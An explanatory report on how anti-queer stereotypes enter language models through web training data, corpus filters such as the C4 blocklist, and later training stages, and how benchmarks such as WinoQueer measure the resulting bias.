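# How Stereotypes About Queer People Pass from Training Data into Language Model Outputs

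## From web text to model output: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the public web, so its predictions draw on what people there habitually write about a group. Queer people are people who are not heterosexual or not cisgender (a cisgender person's gender matches the sex recorded at birth). Much of the web text about them is hostile or sexual, and the lives of some queer people hardly appear in it.

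A stereotype is a generalised belief about a social group that people apply to its members regardless of the individual. *Build for Everyone*, a 2026 framework from the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, warns that training data can represent LGBTQ people in sparse, biased, inaccurate or incomplete ways, and that models may then reproduce stereotyped depictions. Researchers can test whether models do this and who is worse off as a result.

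### How a model picks up an association

Suppose a corpus contains fifty sentences about neighbours. Forty begin "My gay neighbour is" and ten begin "My straight neighbour is", because writers rarely mention that someone is straight. Each sentence has one more word after "is".

| Next word | Count after "My gay neighbour is" | Probability | Count after "My straight neighbour is" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
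| flamboyant | 16 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 |
| kind | 10 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.40 |
| tired | 8 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 |
| retired | 6 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Total | 40 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |

During training the model assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually came next and incurs a penalty of −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the total penalty down. For the sentences about gay neighbours, the total penalty on the last word is

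−(16 log *p*(flamboyant) + 10 log *p*(kind) + 8 log *p*(tired) + 6 log *p*(retired)),

and the probabilities that make this smallest are exactly the shares in the table: 16/40, 10/40, 8/40 and 6/40. Nobody wrote a rule linking gay people to flamboyance. The link is simply what predicts these sentences best.

The probabilities depend on a word's share of the sentences about each group, not on its raw count. Ten of the forty sentences about gay neighbours describe them as kind, compared with four of the ten about straight neighbours. A model trained on this corpus will therefore find "kind" less likely after "gay" (0.25) than after "straight" (0.40), even though the raw count is higher for gay neighbours. Deleting a random half of the sentences about gay neighbours leaves the probabilities unchanged, apart from sampling variation, but gives the model less to learn from. Deleting every sentence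 containing "flamboyant" removes the stereotype, but it also removes sixteen of the forty sentences about gay neighbours and only one of the ten about straight neighbours.

Real models don't store a table of counts. They reuse the same internal numbers across similar contexts, so sentences about gay neighbours also shift the predictions about a gay colleague or a lesbian aunt, including in sentences that nobody has ever written. A count in the corpus is therefore only a rough forecast of the output. The example also assumes an autoregressive model, such as GPT, which predicts each word from the words before it. A masked model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, and so it can run the association backwards: hide the identity word in "My gay neighbour is flamboyant" and the corpus favours "gay" by 16 to 1. (Only part of that lopsidedness is the stereotype. "Flamboyant"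 is four times as likely after "gay" as after "straight", and the corpus also has four times as many sentences about gay neighbours, which together make 16 to 1.)

### Where a stereotype can enter, fade or grow

There are seven stages between a web page and a language model's answer: collecting text, filtering it, pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training, the instructions people give the model when they use it, and the product built around it.

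Collecting training data mostly means taking whatever text is available. *Dolma* (2024) documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers did not try to change the distribution of social groups in the corpus, and they left large-scale correction of social bias to future work.

Filtering means discarding text that developers consider poor or harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found that recent developers mostly don't publish their filters in a form outsiders could replicate. They also ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and checked whose names disappeared. A well-known list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. A filter that keeps text resembling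 pages popular on Reddit removed far more of both, 33.1% for Western women and 44.6% for Western men. So the effect of filtering on a group depends heavily on which filter a developer picks. Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted people only by gender and origin, so their results don't show how filtering affects queer people.

The neighbour example imitates pretraining, the first and largest training stage. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced a real association, between gender and occupation, through this stage. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from the Dolma corpus and counted how often male and female words shared a sentence with the job title. Female words were more common for only 28 occupations. They then had OLMo 7B, a model trained on Dolma, write about the same occupations, and counted again. On a scale from 0 (an even split between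 the genders) to 0.5 (a complete skew to one gender), the average rose from 0.25 in the corpus to 0.35 in the model's output.

The same experiment covered two later stages. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, brought the average down to 0.21. Preference training pushes a model towards answers that people or a scoring model rated higher. After it, the average was 0.25, close to the level of the corpus, but this version of OLMo over-represented *women* in most occupations. A score that records only the size of a skew does not show this reversal. A plausible reason for it is that the rejected answers in the preference data leaned more heavily male than the accepted ones. Some of the change may also come from the prompts, because the base model received unfinished statements to continue while the later versions received questions. Thaler and colleagues counted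 only male and female words, so their result supports the mechanism for queer identities but does not measure it.

The remaining stages come after training. People steer a finished model with instructions, some typed by the user and some placed by a company before the user's text. Instructions don't erase the model's existing biases. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports a moderate correlation (at least 0.47) between a model's bias about sexual orientation before and after prompting for a task. The harm a biased output can do then depends on the product built around the model, because a person checking a draft can correct a skewed guess before it affects anyone, while software that acts alone has no such check. GLAAD warns that automated agents could leave same-sex couples out of housing searches, though it documents no case.

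### Hostility, narrowness and absence

Complaints about how models treat queer people often run together three separate faults.

One is the hostile statement. GLAAD cites a 2024 UNESCO study in which Meta's Llama 2 generated negative content about gay people in roughly 70% of instances and OpenAI's GPT-2 in roughly 60%. Both models are long out of date. GLAAD argues that secrecy about training data makes it effectively impossible for outsiders to determine whether newer models have the same problem. This seems too strong, since outsiders can rerun the prompts on newer models without inspecting the data.

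A narrow portrayal, by contrast, may contain nothing unkind. For example, a model that writes every gay man as witty and well dressed fails to represent most gay men. *Unequal Voices* (2025) asks whether models grant queer characters the full range of human experience, and uses three methods to show that they generate identifiably different text in queer and non-queer contexts.

Another problem is absence, where the model has little or nothing to draw on. *SLAyiNG* (2025) presents a collection of more than 500 queer slang terms, checked by community members, and uses it to distinguish absence from hostility. Several models were unbiased towards queer people, and so would have passed a test for hostility alone, but could not process their slang. Models generally performed worse on terms from African-American and Latine queer communities.

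Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, make similar distinctions between demeaning, stereotyping and erasing. Their example of demeaning is "Obviously bisexuals are messed up". Their example of stereotyping, "Gay men are not very masculine", is more specific because it presents gay men as all alike and different from straight men, and the trait as a mark of being a genuine gay man. Their example of erasing is "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing".

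The categories Corvi and colleagues use don't exactly match hostility, narrowness and absence. They count flattery that reduces a group to one trait, such as calling its members "so brave", as demeaning, whereas it fits better under narrow portrayal here. More importantly, they classify single utterances, and absence often can't be seen in one. For example, a bedtime story about a mother and a father erases nobody on its own. If a thousand bedtime stories include no queer parents, that is erasure, but people can only detect it by counting across all the stories.

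A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another or leave it unchanged. Deleting hostile text from a corpus should reduce hostile output, but it can worsen absence if much of the text that mentions the group is hostile or a filter wrongly flags it as hostile. Adding news reports about discrimination would reduce absence but might leave the portrayal as narrow as before.

### Representational and allocative harm

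Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, use a standard division of the resulting harms into representational and allocative (they write "allocational"). Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise its existence, as in this completion from the UNESCO study: "The gay person was regarded as a freak." Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, so that members of a group get less of a good or more of a burden. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, cite an example from emergency medicine, where models recommended mental health interventions for patients from LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times more often than was clinically appropriate.

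Representational harm may lead to allocative harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this could happen. Skewed pretraining text can leave a model with assumptions about who is employable or creditworthy, and later training can add the annotators' own norms of professional behaviour. But researchers have more often assumed this connection than tested it. Of the 146 papers on bias that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues also object in principle to treating representational harm as a warning sign of allocative harm, because a demeaning portrayal does damage even if no one loses a job over it.

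Representational harm is hard to measure. Corvi and colleagues separate what a system does, such as producing a stereotyping sentence, from the effects on people, such as a change in what readers believe or how they feel. Counting stereotyping sentences measures the system's behaviour, but learning about the effects requires studying people.

### Testing the model and testing the use

An upstream evaluation tests the model itself, before anyone puts it to a particular use, while a downstream evaluation tests what the model does in a task or product. Many papers call these "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" evaluations. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) presents an upstream benchmark that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a harmful sentence when it is about a queer person than when it is about a straight or cisgender person. A score of 50 means no overall preference.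 In the neighbour corpus, "flamboyant" has a probability of 0.40 after "gay" and 0.10 after "straight", so that pair would raise the score. In a downstream evaluation, Chang and colleagues gave four models questions and invented patient notes, most of them in versions with and without an LGBTQIA+ identity, and had medically trained reviewers judge the answers.

The line between measuring a model's probabilities and testing its behaviour in a task is blurry, as Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias in Language Models*. If a model trained on the neighbour corpus completes "My gay neighbour is" a thousand times, about 400 of the completions will be "flamboyant". This looks like a test of behaviour, but it recovers the same 0.40 probability that could be read directly from the model. Lum and colleagues think it matters more whether a test resembles something people actually do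 with a model. They compared abstract tests of gender and occupation with tests that used bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises. The model that looked least biased in the abstract tests was the least biased in realistic writing no more often than chance would predict.

For queer people, it matters both whether a stereotype in the training data affects a model's upstream benchmark score and whether that score predicts harm when the model is used. The score could reflect the stereotype without predicting harm, in which case a developer could lower the score in good faith without improving anyone's life.

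### When the answers ought to differ

Many downstream tests use an identity swap, which means changing only the stated identity in a prompt and comparing the answers. Most benchmarks treat any difference as bias, though it may not be. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and judged that 32 of them treat groups as interchangeable.

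A model is sometimes right to change its answer when the identity in a prompt is swapped. Chang and colleagues include a gay man with a runny nose and two days of coughing, whose sexuality should not affect the list of likely causes. They also include a man who has sex with men and wants preventive care, for whom US guidelines recommend specific tests. A model that gave him the same answer as everyone else would pass a naive swap test but leave out the recommended tests. It is sensible to decide for each case, before running the swap, whether the answers should match. Wang and colleagues build this into their benchmarks. Half the questions call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same, so a model that always does one or the other cannot score well.

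It is less clear why models get the first half wrong. The usual explanation is that they can't recognise relevant differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they often can, but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule to apply. In support of this, having models identify the relevant differences before deciding worked significantly better than one-step prompting across four benchmarks and ten models. If that is correct, identical answers to a gay and a straight patient may reflect this default, and are weak evidence that the model has assessed whether sexuality matters to the case.

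## The C4 web corpus and the filters that removed queer text

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a well-documented case in which a filter removed queer text from training data. Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2020 and used it to train T5, an influential early language model. Although the corpus and its methods are old, outsiders can still compare C4 with and without its word filter, which is rarely possible with the training data of newer models.

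### One listed word removes the whole page

Raffel and colleagues started from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They dropped lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark. They also dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. To remove offensive text, they discarded the whole page if it contained any word on a public blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

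The list came from a search engine, whose developers wanted to keep such words out of autocomplete suggestions. It includes slurs, but also "porn" and "sex". An overly broad list does little harm in autocomplete, since users can type the rest of the word themselves. But when the list is used to filter a corpus, one match removes the entire page, whatever else is on it.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist removes 8% of the pages, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, but it removes 21% of the text because the discarded pages average roughly 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so the blocklist probably removes a larger share of essays and medical guides than of product descriptions. Raffel and colleagues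 also derived T5's English vocabulary from the filtered text, so the model has no single token for "sex" and processes the word as "s" followed by "ex".

### Which pages disappeared

To find out what the blocklist had removed, Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 excluded pages and grouped them into 50 clusters by their distinctive words. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The remaining 69% of pages were not all harmless, since some clusters consisted of hate speech, and any cluster could include pages that didn't fit its main topic.

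They then tested whether the blocklist removed pages about some groups more often than others. They searched for 22 word patterns that name a gender identity, sexual orientation, race or religion, and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each pattern and removal. PMI compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log₂ [ *p*(mention and removal) / ( *p*(mention) × *p*(removal) ) ]

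Suppose a blocklist removes 80 of the 1,000 pages in a corpus, including eight of the 20 that mention lesbians. If mentioning lesbians made no difference, it would remove 8% of the 20, or 1.6 pages. It removes five times as many, so the PMI is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. Suppose it also removes four of the 100 pages that mention Christians. That is half the eight expected by chance, so the PMI is −1. A PMI of zero would mean no association.

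PMI doesn't depend directly on how common a group's name is, so it is useful for comparing large and small groups. However, it is sensitive to page length. Long pages are more likely to contain an identity word and also more likely to contain a listed word, which raises the PMI of every identity. Differences between identities are therefore more informative than how far any one identity's PMI is from zero.

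The patterns with the highest PMI all named sexual orientations: lesbian, gay, heterosexual, homosexual and bisexual. Racial and ethnic identities scored lower. Since "heterosexual" also scored high, the blocklist seems to have removed discussion of sexuality in general. But it probably removed a larger share of the text about queer people, because writers usually mention that a couple is lesbian and rarely mention that a couple is straight.

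Dodge and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 removed documents by hand and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the removed pages were therefore what the blocklist was meant to catch, though a substantial minority were not. A high PMI thus doesn't show that the removals were mistakes. Several of the wrongly removed pages concerned same-sex marriage or dating, and the filter probably caught them because "same-sex marriage" contains the listed word "sex".

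The blocklist also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. Black queer writers may therefore have lost text both when they wrote about queer topics and when they wrote in African American English, although nobody measured the overlap. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists to build web corpora.

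### Later filters and who counted queer text

Developers have since added other kinds of filter, and researchers have audited several. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined filters that select for text quality and for English in *AboutMe*. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined the filtering of data for image models in *Who's in and who's out?*. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) followed up on Stranisci and Hardmeier's 2025 comparison of seven filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Only some of these researchers counted queer text separately.

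| Audit | What was filtered | What the researchers measured | Separate count of queer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | C4 web pages, with one blocklist | PMI between identity words and removal | Yes |
| Lucy and colleagues | Pages from 10.3 million websites, with ten quality and language filters | Removal by a site's topic, its creator's role and its location | No |
| Hong and colleagues | 12.8 million image–text pairs, with a filter for how well text and image match | Share of pairs kept, by identity word | Yes |
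| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Text naming people, with seven filters | Names removed, by gender and origin | No |
| Stranisci and colleagues | Web sentences, with four filters and three moderation models | Share flagged, by gender identity and region | Transgender and nonbinary people only |

Lucy and colleagues used websites' "about" pages to identify their creators. None of the ten filters they studied targets sex or hate, yet removal rates varied widely by subject. One set of rules, which checks features such as length, repetition and symbols, removed 47% of pages from a cluster of women's fashion sites but 19% from a cluster of legal sites, and 42% of pages by jewellery designers but 16% of those by counsellors. The researchers left out race and gender because "about" pages state them less often and guessing them risks errors, so the study doesn't show how such filters treat a lesbian book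 club's website.

Hong and colleagues studied a filter from DataComp, a benchmark for building image–text datasets. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well text matches an image, and keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs. Hong and colleagues reused the identity patterns from the C4 audit and found much the same result. Texts containing "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed far less often than texts with other identity words. OpenAI didn't train CLIP to detect offensive content, so removing blocklists wouldn't be enough to end the disparity. The cause is less certain, because Hong and colleagues could not rule out differences between websites. Those that mention queer people might, for example, describe their images less accurately.

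They use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a group is already scarce in the raw data and the filter then removes it at a higher rate than others. Their clearest figures are for gender. Among images with a single face, recognition software labelled 42% more as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards.

Sexual content is difficult to filter out without also losing many mentions of queer people, as an older dataset, LAION-400M, shows. It contains 400 million image–text pairs from Common Crawl, and developers have used it widely to train image generators. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) found that sexual topics were prominent among those accompanying queer identity terms in the dataset's text. "LGBT Porn" was even the most common topic for "heterosexuality". The paper estimates that filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half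 the instances of some identity terms. Developers would then have to choose between a dataset that presents these groups largely through pornography and one that mentions them much less often.

In their 2026 follow-up, Stranisci and colleagues ran the C4 blocklist on web pages from August 2024. The blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't mean that the blocklist would delete three quarters of all web text about transgender people. The gap also depends on the filter. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people. Stranisci and colleagues did not count sexual orientation,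 so there is no recent figure to compare with the C4 audit's results for "lesbian" and "gay".

### What open corpora document

Developers of open corpora describe their filters, and *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) summarises how several of these corpora handle harmful text. FineWeb excludes pages whose web addresses are on a blacklist. ROOTS, the corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM, excludes texts with a high proportion of words typical of pornographic spam, which is less strict than discarding a page for one word. Dolma uses classifiers that its developers trained to recognise hate and sexual content.

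These descriptions explain what the developers meant to remove, but not how much text about queer people they removed along with it. Stranisci and Hardmeier call Dolma a notable exception to the general neglect of side effects because its developers tested their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. That test is useful, but it doesn't cover sexuality or gender identity. In a partial check from outside the project, *SLAyiNG* found that the same classifier flagged 7.81% of harmless sentences containing queer slang.

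Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish each word list along with how often it flags text about different groups. This would take little extra work, since anyone who can run a filter over a corpus can also count identity words before and after filtering.

### Keeping hostile text and discarding ordinary text

Filters mistakenly keep hostile pages about queer people and discard ordinary ones, and word lists are prone to both errors. A word list keeps a sermon that condemns homosexuality in polite language, because the sermon contains no listed word, but removes a frank guide to safer sex.

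Later filters have similar problems. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality filter that keeps text resembling Wikipedia. It discarded 15% of sentences but kept 90.5% of the sentences that harm filters had flagged. Harm filters also differ in what they flag. The classifier Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged.

Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept praises two characters, a young lesbian and a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not the error rate for the web as a whole. Two readers are also very few for a judgement this subjective.

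Whether a filter makes the remaining text more hostile depends on both the share of ordinary pages it removes and the share of hostile pages it keeps. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages about lesbians, of which 600 are hostile and 400 are ordinary. Two filters each remove 60% of the ordinary pages, but filter A removes 50% of the hostile ones and filter B removes 90%. The hostile share of the remaining pages rises from 60% to about 65% with filter A and falls to about 27% with filter B.

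| | Before filtering | After filter A | After filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages | 600 | 300 | 60 |
| Ordinary pages | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Hostile share | 60% | 65% | 27% |

Filter A removes 300 hostile pages but raises the proportion of hostile pages in the corpus, because it removes ordinary pages at a higher rate. Filter B lowers that proportion considerably but leaves only 160 ordinary pages for a model to learn from.

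C4's blocklist probably resembled filter B if sexual and offensive content are counted together. Among the removed pages that were checked, about 64% of those mentioning "gay" were sexual or offensive. The blocklist would have made the balance worse only if that share were even higher among the pages it kept, which seems unlikely for pages without a single listed word. The answer could be different for hostility alone, since removing pornography does nothing about politely worded condemnation. Settling this would require checking the kept pages as well. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests how to do so at scale. It describes a pipeline built for Common Crawl that detects mentions of demographic groups and then classifies the attitude of the surrounding language towards them.

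### The case for filtering anyway

None of this justifies training on raw web text. If much of what the web contains about lesbians is pornography, developers who leave it all in are also choosing how a model will portray them. Díaz and colleagues add that people often publish sexual material without the consent of the sex workers in it, and that few uses of an image generator need it.

Arnett and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that training data is the most dependable place to intervene when a developer releases a model for anyone to download. The developer can't check each answer before the user sees it, as a company running its own chatbot can, and users can undo safety training. Stranisci and colleagues also cite earlier research in which toxicity filtering reduced unsafe output but lowered benchmark performance somewhat.

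There are alternatives to deleting pages. Díaz and colleagues suggest rebalancing a dataset after filtering, or tagging sexual text so that a model learns to recognise it without readily producing it. Arnett and colleagues work with public-domain books and newspapers, many from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Prejudice is common in these sources, but there is too little text to discard much of it. They score each passage from 0 to 3 for five kinds of harm, keep the mildly harmful passages with a content warning, and have the worst rewritten. Their human annotators ignored slurs when scoring, so that particular words would not determine the score.

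This seems clearly better than a blocklist, but it has two drawbacks for queer text. One of the five categories combines sexism, homophobia, transphobia and sexual harassment, so a developer can't tell from the score how much of the harm concerns queer people. Also, rewritten passages may be harmless, but they don't add anything in queer people's own words.

### Does the corpus cause the behaviour?

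Dodge and colleagues describe poor performance on text from and about minorities as a direct consequence of removing such text from training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They did find that a model's ethnic bias paralleled the sentiment in C4. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model derived from T5, favoured Jewish people over Arab people when it had to pick one for a positive or negative description. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". They acknowledge that this doesn't establish a causal link.

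Thaler and colleagues studied gender and occupation more thoroughly, using more than three million generated texts. The base OLMo model's associations correlated strongly with those in its training corpus, Dolma. The wording of the prompt and the settings for generating text explained less than 3% of the variation in how often the texts were about women. After fine-tuning and preference training, the correlation with the corpus was only moderate to low.

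These later stages can act differently, as the results for individual sectors show. In this table, as before, 0 means an even split and 0.5 means a complete skew to one gender.

| Sector | Dolma corpus | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
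| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

In computing, fine-tuning almost eliminated a skew that the base model shared with the corpus. In healthcare support, the tuned versions were skewed even though the corpus and the base model were nearly balanced. So a finished chatbot's stereotypes don't necessarily come from its pretraining corpus.

The correlation for the base model is strong, but it doesn't prove causation. Thaler and colleagues studied one corpus and one family of models, and their word counts correlate with many other features of the text, such as how writers describe a job when they don't mention gender. To show causation, researchers have to change the text, retrain the model and compare the results.

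*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation (2026)* treats filtering choices as interventions on the training data, and notes that fully retraining a model for every candidate data mixture is often infeasible. *Rewriting History (2025)* describes a method for modifying pretraining documents and retraining on them to test specific hypotheses, including some about gender bias.

Small models make such experiments practical. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) added a gender-reversed copy of each sentence containing a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. A model trained on this corpus did not develop the original model's steadily growing bias. To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, the paper also trained a model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Its bias fell only slightly. The main experiment gave consistent results when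 repeated with different random starting points. This is good evidence that the balance of gendered text causes at least part of the bias in small models.

There seems to be no equivalent study for queer identities. The closest is an experiment in *SLAyiNG* that compared 25 versions of a model of about one billion parameters, each trained on a different corpus. The versions that were worse at predicting queer slang tended to show less bias against queer people on the WinoQueer benchmark. This may be because corpora with more queer content also contain more stereotypes, so a model learns both. If so, a filter that removes queer text could lower a model's bias score while making it worse at understanding queer users. But the correlation was weak (−0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to 0.07) and may be due to chance, and nobody measured how much queer content each corpus held.

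A second experiment in *SLAyiNG* did change the training text. Further training on harmless slang sentences reduced a model's WinoQueer score for every queer group tested. However, the comparison was with the original model, so it does not separate the effect of queer text from that of additional training. The experiment also tested adding queer text at the end of pretraining rather than filtering it out at the start.

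Researchers could use the two versions of C4 to test the blocklist's effect. They could train one small model on the corpus with the blocklist applied, another on the corpus without it, and a third after deleting random pages similar in length to those the blocklist removed. If the first model handled queer text worse than the third, the difference would come from which pages the blocklist removed, not just how many.

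## The WinoQueer benchmark and its German and Dutch versions

WinoQueer, published in 2023, is the usual English benchmark for testing whether a filter or a training method changes how a model treats queer people. It pairs each stereotype about queer people with the same statement about straight or cisgender people. Teams in Norway, Germany and the Netherlands have since built versions in their own languages. The German and Dutch averages were much closer than the English ones to 50, the score for no overall preference, but much of the difference may be due to the method rather than the models.

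### From crowdworkers to a survey of queer people

WinoQueer takes its format from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that Nikita Nangia and colleagues published in 2020. Crowdworkers supplied the stereotypes for CrowS-Pairs' 1,508 sentence pairs, which cover nine kinds of bias. In one pair about sexual orientation, Danny has to force his partner, James in one sentence and Judy in the other, to watch football with him. Bergstrand and Gambäck (2024) explain in *Detecting and Mitigating LGBTQIA+ Bias in Large Norwegian Language Models* that CrowS-Pairs reduces orientation to gay or straight, omits queer gender identities, and often leaves it unclear which stereotype a pair tests. The football pair presumably tests the idea that gay men dislike football, but the sentence with Judy fits the equally familiar idea that women dislike it, so a model that had learned both might show no preference.

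*Towards WinoQueer* (Felkner, Chang and colleagues, 2022) presented a first version, written without a survey. It paired sentences about straight and queer couples, such as "James held hands with her" and "James held hands with him", and a high score meant that the model found the *straight* sentence more probable. BERT-base scored 73.8, while SpanBERT-base, a related model, scored 46.0. This tested whether a model treats queer couples as unusual, which is closer to absence than to stereotyping. The sentences in the 2023 benchmark are mostly insults, and a high score instead means that the model finds them more probable when they are about queer people.

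For the 2023 version, the developers asked 295 queer adults which stereotypes they had encountered. They drew 177 predicates from the answers, such as "are abnormal" and "are a danger to children". Every stereotype in WinoQueer is therefore one that a respondent reported facing, which may not be true of CrowS-Pairs. But the respondents were mostly American and skewed young, and too few were Black, Latino or Native American.

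Eleven templates turn the predicates into sentences. One template has the form "All … people are …", and another starts with a first name, as in "Daniel is gay and confused". The developers combined the templates with 60 names and nine labels: LGBTQ, queer, gay, lesbian, bisexual, pansexual, asexual, transgender and nonbinary. In the comparison sentence, "straight" or "heterosexual" replaces a sexual orientation, and "cis" or "cisgender" replaces "transgender" or "nonbinary". The umbrella terms "queer" and "LGBTQ" are compared with all four.

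WinoQueer has 45,540 pairs, because each predicate is combined only with certain identities and with templates that it fits grammatically. Combining all the elements freely would give more than a million sentences. The pairs are spread very unevenly across identities. "LGBTQ" and "queer" account for 44% of the pairs, lesbians for 4.3% and nonbinary people for 3.8%. Individual stereotypes also carry very different weights. A template that includes a name can turn one stereotype about bisexual people into 120 pairs (60 names times two comparison words), while a template without a name yields two.

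### Scoring one pair by hand

The sentences in a pair share every word except the label. WinoQueer scores only the shared words, because including the label would partly measure how common words like "bisexual" and "straight" are. For a masked model, the score of a sentence *S* with shared words *u*₁ to *u*ₙ is

score(*S*) = 100 × Σ log P(*u*ᵢ | all the other words in *S*).

The program hides one shared word at a time, looks up the probability that the model gives to the hidden word, and adds the logarithms. An autoregressive model sees only what comes before a word, so its formula is

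score(*S*) = 100 × Σ log P(*u*ᵢ | the words before *u*ᵢ in *S*).

A pair counts as a stereotypical preference if the sentence about the queer person has the higher score. The benchmark score is the percentage of pairs that meet this condition.

Take the pair "All bisexual people are confused" and "All straight people are confused". The probabilities here are invented.

| Shared word | Masked model, "bisexual" | Masked model, "straight" | Autoregressive model, "bisexual" | Autoregressive model, "straight" |
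|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| people | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| are | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| confused | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Score | −713 | −805 | −1,363 | −1,473 |

For the masked model, the natural logarithms in the "bisexual" column add up to −7.13 and those in the "straight" column to −8.05. Multiplying by 100 gives −713 and −805, so the pair counts as a stereotypical preference. This seems right, since the model gives "confused" twice the probability when the sentence is about bisexual people.

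The pair also counts as a stereotypical preference for the autoregressive model, but this result is misleading. The model assigns "confused" only half as much probability after "bisexual people are" as after "straight people are". This difference is outweighed by the word "people", which is much more likely after "bisexual" than after "straight", since "straight" can precede many other words, such as "lines" or "away". The formula adds up the scores of all the shared words, not only the ones that express the stereotype, so an irrelevant word can determine the result.

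### A correction that reversed one finding

The developers scored 20 English models, all of them small by current standards. In October 2024 they corrected a bug in their evaluation code, and the results changed considerably. The original version gave GPT-2 a score of 97.9 and the nine autoregressive models a mean of 92.3. In the corrected version, the mean across all 20 models is 66.5, and the highest score is 79.8, for BART-base. (BART has one part that resembles BERT and one that resembles GPT, so it belongs to neither type.)

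The corrected paper still says that autoregressive models are more biased than masked ones, but the corrected scores point slightly the other way. The nine masked models have a mean score of 67.08, while the nine autoregressive models have a mean of about 64.3. The second figure is calculated from the mean of 66.50 for all 20 models, after removing the masked models and the two BART models.

| Type of model | Number | Sum of scores | Mean |
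|---|---|---|---|
| Masked (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT) | 9 | 603.72 | 67.1 |
| BART | 2 | 147.71 | 73.9 |
| Autoregressive (GPT-2, BLOOM, OPT) | 9 | 578.57 | 64.3 |
| All | 20 | 1,330.00 | 66.5 |

A difference of less than three points between two groups of nine models is too small to show that either type is more biased. The two types also have different scoring formulas, and the developers warn that one formula may make its models look more biased than the other does.

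*Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (Morch and Braun, 2026) reports higher scores for masked models than for autoregressive ones. This matches the corrected English table, but the paper relies on the outdated claim and so describes it as a contrast with the English results. The pattern holds only on the pairs translated from WinoQueer, where the four masked models average 53.8 and the four autoregressive models 44.4. On the other dataset, new pairs from a German survey, the averages are 53.6 and 58.9.

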